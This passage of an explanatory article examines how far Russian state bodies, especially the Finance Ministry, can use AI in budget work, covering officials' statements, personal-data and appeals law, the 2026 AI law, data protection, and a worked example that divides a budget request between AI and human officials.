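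Peskov told РИА Новости on 2 October that presidential administration staff use neural networks "quite actively" to process reference information, but not to prepare reports for the president. In the same story, the agency cited Putin's position that AI can and should serve as a tool while final decisions remain with people. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the administration, has said that AI cannot replace people and that combining the two gives the best result, according to Говорит Москва.

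### Siluanov's earlier view of AI and the budget

Before October, Siluanov had said it was premature to hand the preparation of the state budget entirely to AI. Neural networks could help specialists with calculations and processing requests, he said, but could not make all the decisions themselves.

Siluanov probably expressed this view in early 2026 or before. Life.ru repeated it under his October remark without giving a date, but linked to its earlier article. If the site numbers its articles in order, that article came about 73,000 places before another published on 26 July 2026. Even if the site published 500 articles a day, the gap would be nearly five months.

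The two remarks are consistent, since the earlier one was about who decides on the budget and the October one was about how many people the state needs. The tasks Siluanov was willing to give to AI, calculations and requests, are close to the ministry's pilots for forecasting revenue and checking applications. He had not yet drawn a conclusion about staff from them, at least in Life.ru's summary.

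He also said "premature", while Kim said "never". His objection could stop applying as models improve, but Kim's argument about responsibility would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

### Responsibility, appeals and mistakes

Russian law provides several reasons to keep officials involved. The 2006 law on personal data generally bars agencies from making decisions with legal consequences for a person solely through automated processing of that person's data. It allows exceptions if the person consents in writing or another federal law permits it, but the person may still object. An agency could therefore use AI to assess a benefit application, but an official would normally have to make the decision.

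A person who receives a refusal can complain to a higher official or go to court. Another 2006 law, on citizens' appeals, requires an answer signed by the head of the agency or an authorized person. It also forbids the agency to send a complaint to the official whose decision is being challenged. If an agency used the same AI model to make the decision and review the complaint, it would follow the wording of that rule but defeat its purpose, because the model could easily repeat its mistake.

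In court, the agency has to prove that its refusal was lawful by showing which facts and which rule it was based on. A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so its recommendation would be poor evidence, and the official needs reasons that don't depend on it.

Traffic fines show how little work an official's signature can involve. A camera records the offence, software finds the owner of the car, and a police officer signs the ruling electronically. In 2016 Moscow's traffic police fined a driver because the camera system had registered the car's shadow crossing a solid line. They later cancelled the fine. Anyone who looked at the photograph would have seen the error, so the officer evidently signed without checking it, although the signature did give the driver someone to complain to.

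If a register lists the wrong income for a family, an AI model will recommend the wrong benefit even if it reads the register perfectly. An official may catch the mistake by phoning the family, but not by rereading the record.

### The 2026 AI law and the ministry's draft rules

Putin signed Russia's framework law on AI on 26 July 2026, after the Duma passed it on 8 July and the Federation Council approved it on 17 July. Its first clause, which Vesti quoted, limits the law to the development, introduction and use of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that can write text or analyse data. The law should cover a language model that reads budget requests, but probably not the tax service's invoice matching.

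The law aims, among other things, to make public administration more effective, according to Говорит Москва, and its principles include human rights and freedoms, according to the IT publisher Открытые системы. Российская газета reported that the law also divides powers over AI between the president, the government, federal agencies, state corporations and the central bank. None of these outlets described a rule on who is responsible for an official decision made with AI. Grigorenko said in September that a second package of measures was not under discussion, according to a Vesti headline, so more legislation does not seem close.

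Borisova told ABN24 that, as of 1 November, the Finance Ministry was preparing its own documents on responsibility for decisions involving AI. She did not say whom they would make responsible, and how many posts AI can replace depends heavily on that. An official who signs a decision and must answer for every mistake the AI makes will sensibly repeat the whole check. The official can safely spend less time on ordinary cases if they answer only for following the procedure and whoever approved the tool answers for its quality.

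Data protection is also unsettled. In August Andrei Svintsov, deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, said there were "no restrictions" on officials and deputies using neural networks. He expected the new law to lead to closed models, probably cut off from the open internet, at institutions with sensitive information, such as the Duma, the Defence Ministry and the Finance Ministry, according to parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. He can only have meant that there were no rules written specially for AI, because an official who pastes a state secret into a public chatbot already breaks the secrecy law.

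The law's categories offer only part of that protection. "Sovereign" models may contain only Russian components, while "national" ones may also use open foreign components. The categories depend on where a model comes from, and even a wholly Russian model can leak data if an agency runs it carelessly. The law also gives developers of both kinds access to state data, Life.ru reported, so more organisations may handle it.

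The Duma deputy Dmitry Shatunov plans to test Russian and foreign neural networks on legal analysis, briefing notes and citizens' appeals, according to the business site rb.ru. Appeals often contain names, addresses and information about illness or debt. Staff would have to remove these details before using a foreign service, which could take more time than the AI saves.

### One budget request, step by step

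Suppose an agency asks the Finance Ministry for 500 million roubles to equip 40 food-testing laboratories at 12.5 million each. The table divides the work on this request between AI and people.

| Step | What AI could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request | Draft the justification and fill in the form | The agency's head decides to ask for the money and signs |
| Checking the papers | Find missing documents and the legal basis | A specialist decides unusual cases |
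| Checking the sums | Compare figures across documents and recalculate | A specialist questions doubtful prices |
| Looking for overlaps | List similar programmes | A specialist judges whether both are needed |
| Giving the ministry's opinion | Draft it from the results of the checks | An authorised official settles the amount and signs |
| Resolving a dispute | Summarise both positions | Ministers decide |
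| Adopting the budget | Prepare tables and explanatory notes | The government submits the draft, parliament votes and the president signs |

If an annex lists only 38 laboratories, AI can find the discrepancy and calculate that the request is 25 million roubles too high. It can also report that another ministry already pays for testing in some of the same towns, and it could even recommend refusing the request. But choosing whether to spend the money on food safety or roads is a political decision, and the people who make it have to defend it in parliament.

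T1's criteria for choosing work to automate lead to a similar division. The company recommends tasks that staff repeat at least weekly, that follow a template, and in which an AI error can be corrected within minutes. It wants a person involved in critical decisions. Checking the papers would meet these conditions in the busy season, but nobody can correct a wrong allocation within minutes once parliament has passed the budget. T1 also looks for operations that take more than 30 minutes each, which would exclude assigning documents, a seven-minute job that the ministry plans to speed up. That threshold is too crude, because a short task can be worth automating if staff do it often enough.

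The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people the ministry needs, because signing takes seconds while reading takes hours. Checking 1,000 requests at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year. AI would save almost none of that time if the person who signs had to check everything again. If specialists read only 200 unusual requests and 40 of the others chosen at random, they would need 480 hours. The ministry would save 1,520 hours, about three-quarters of a post, and an official would still sign every request.
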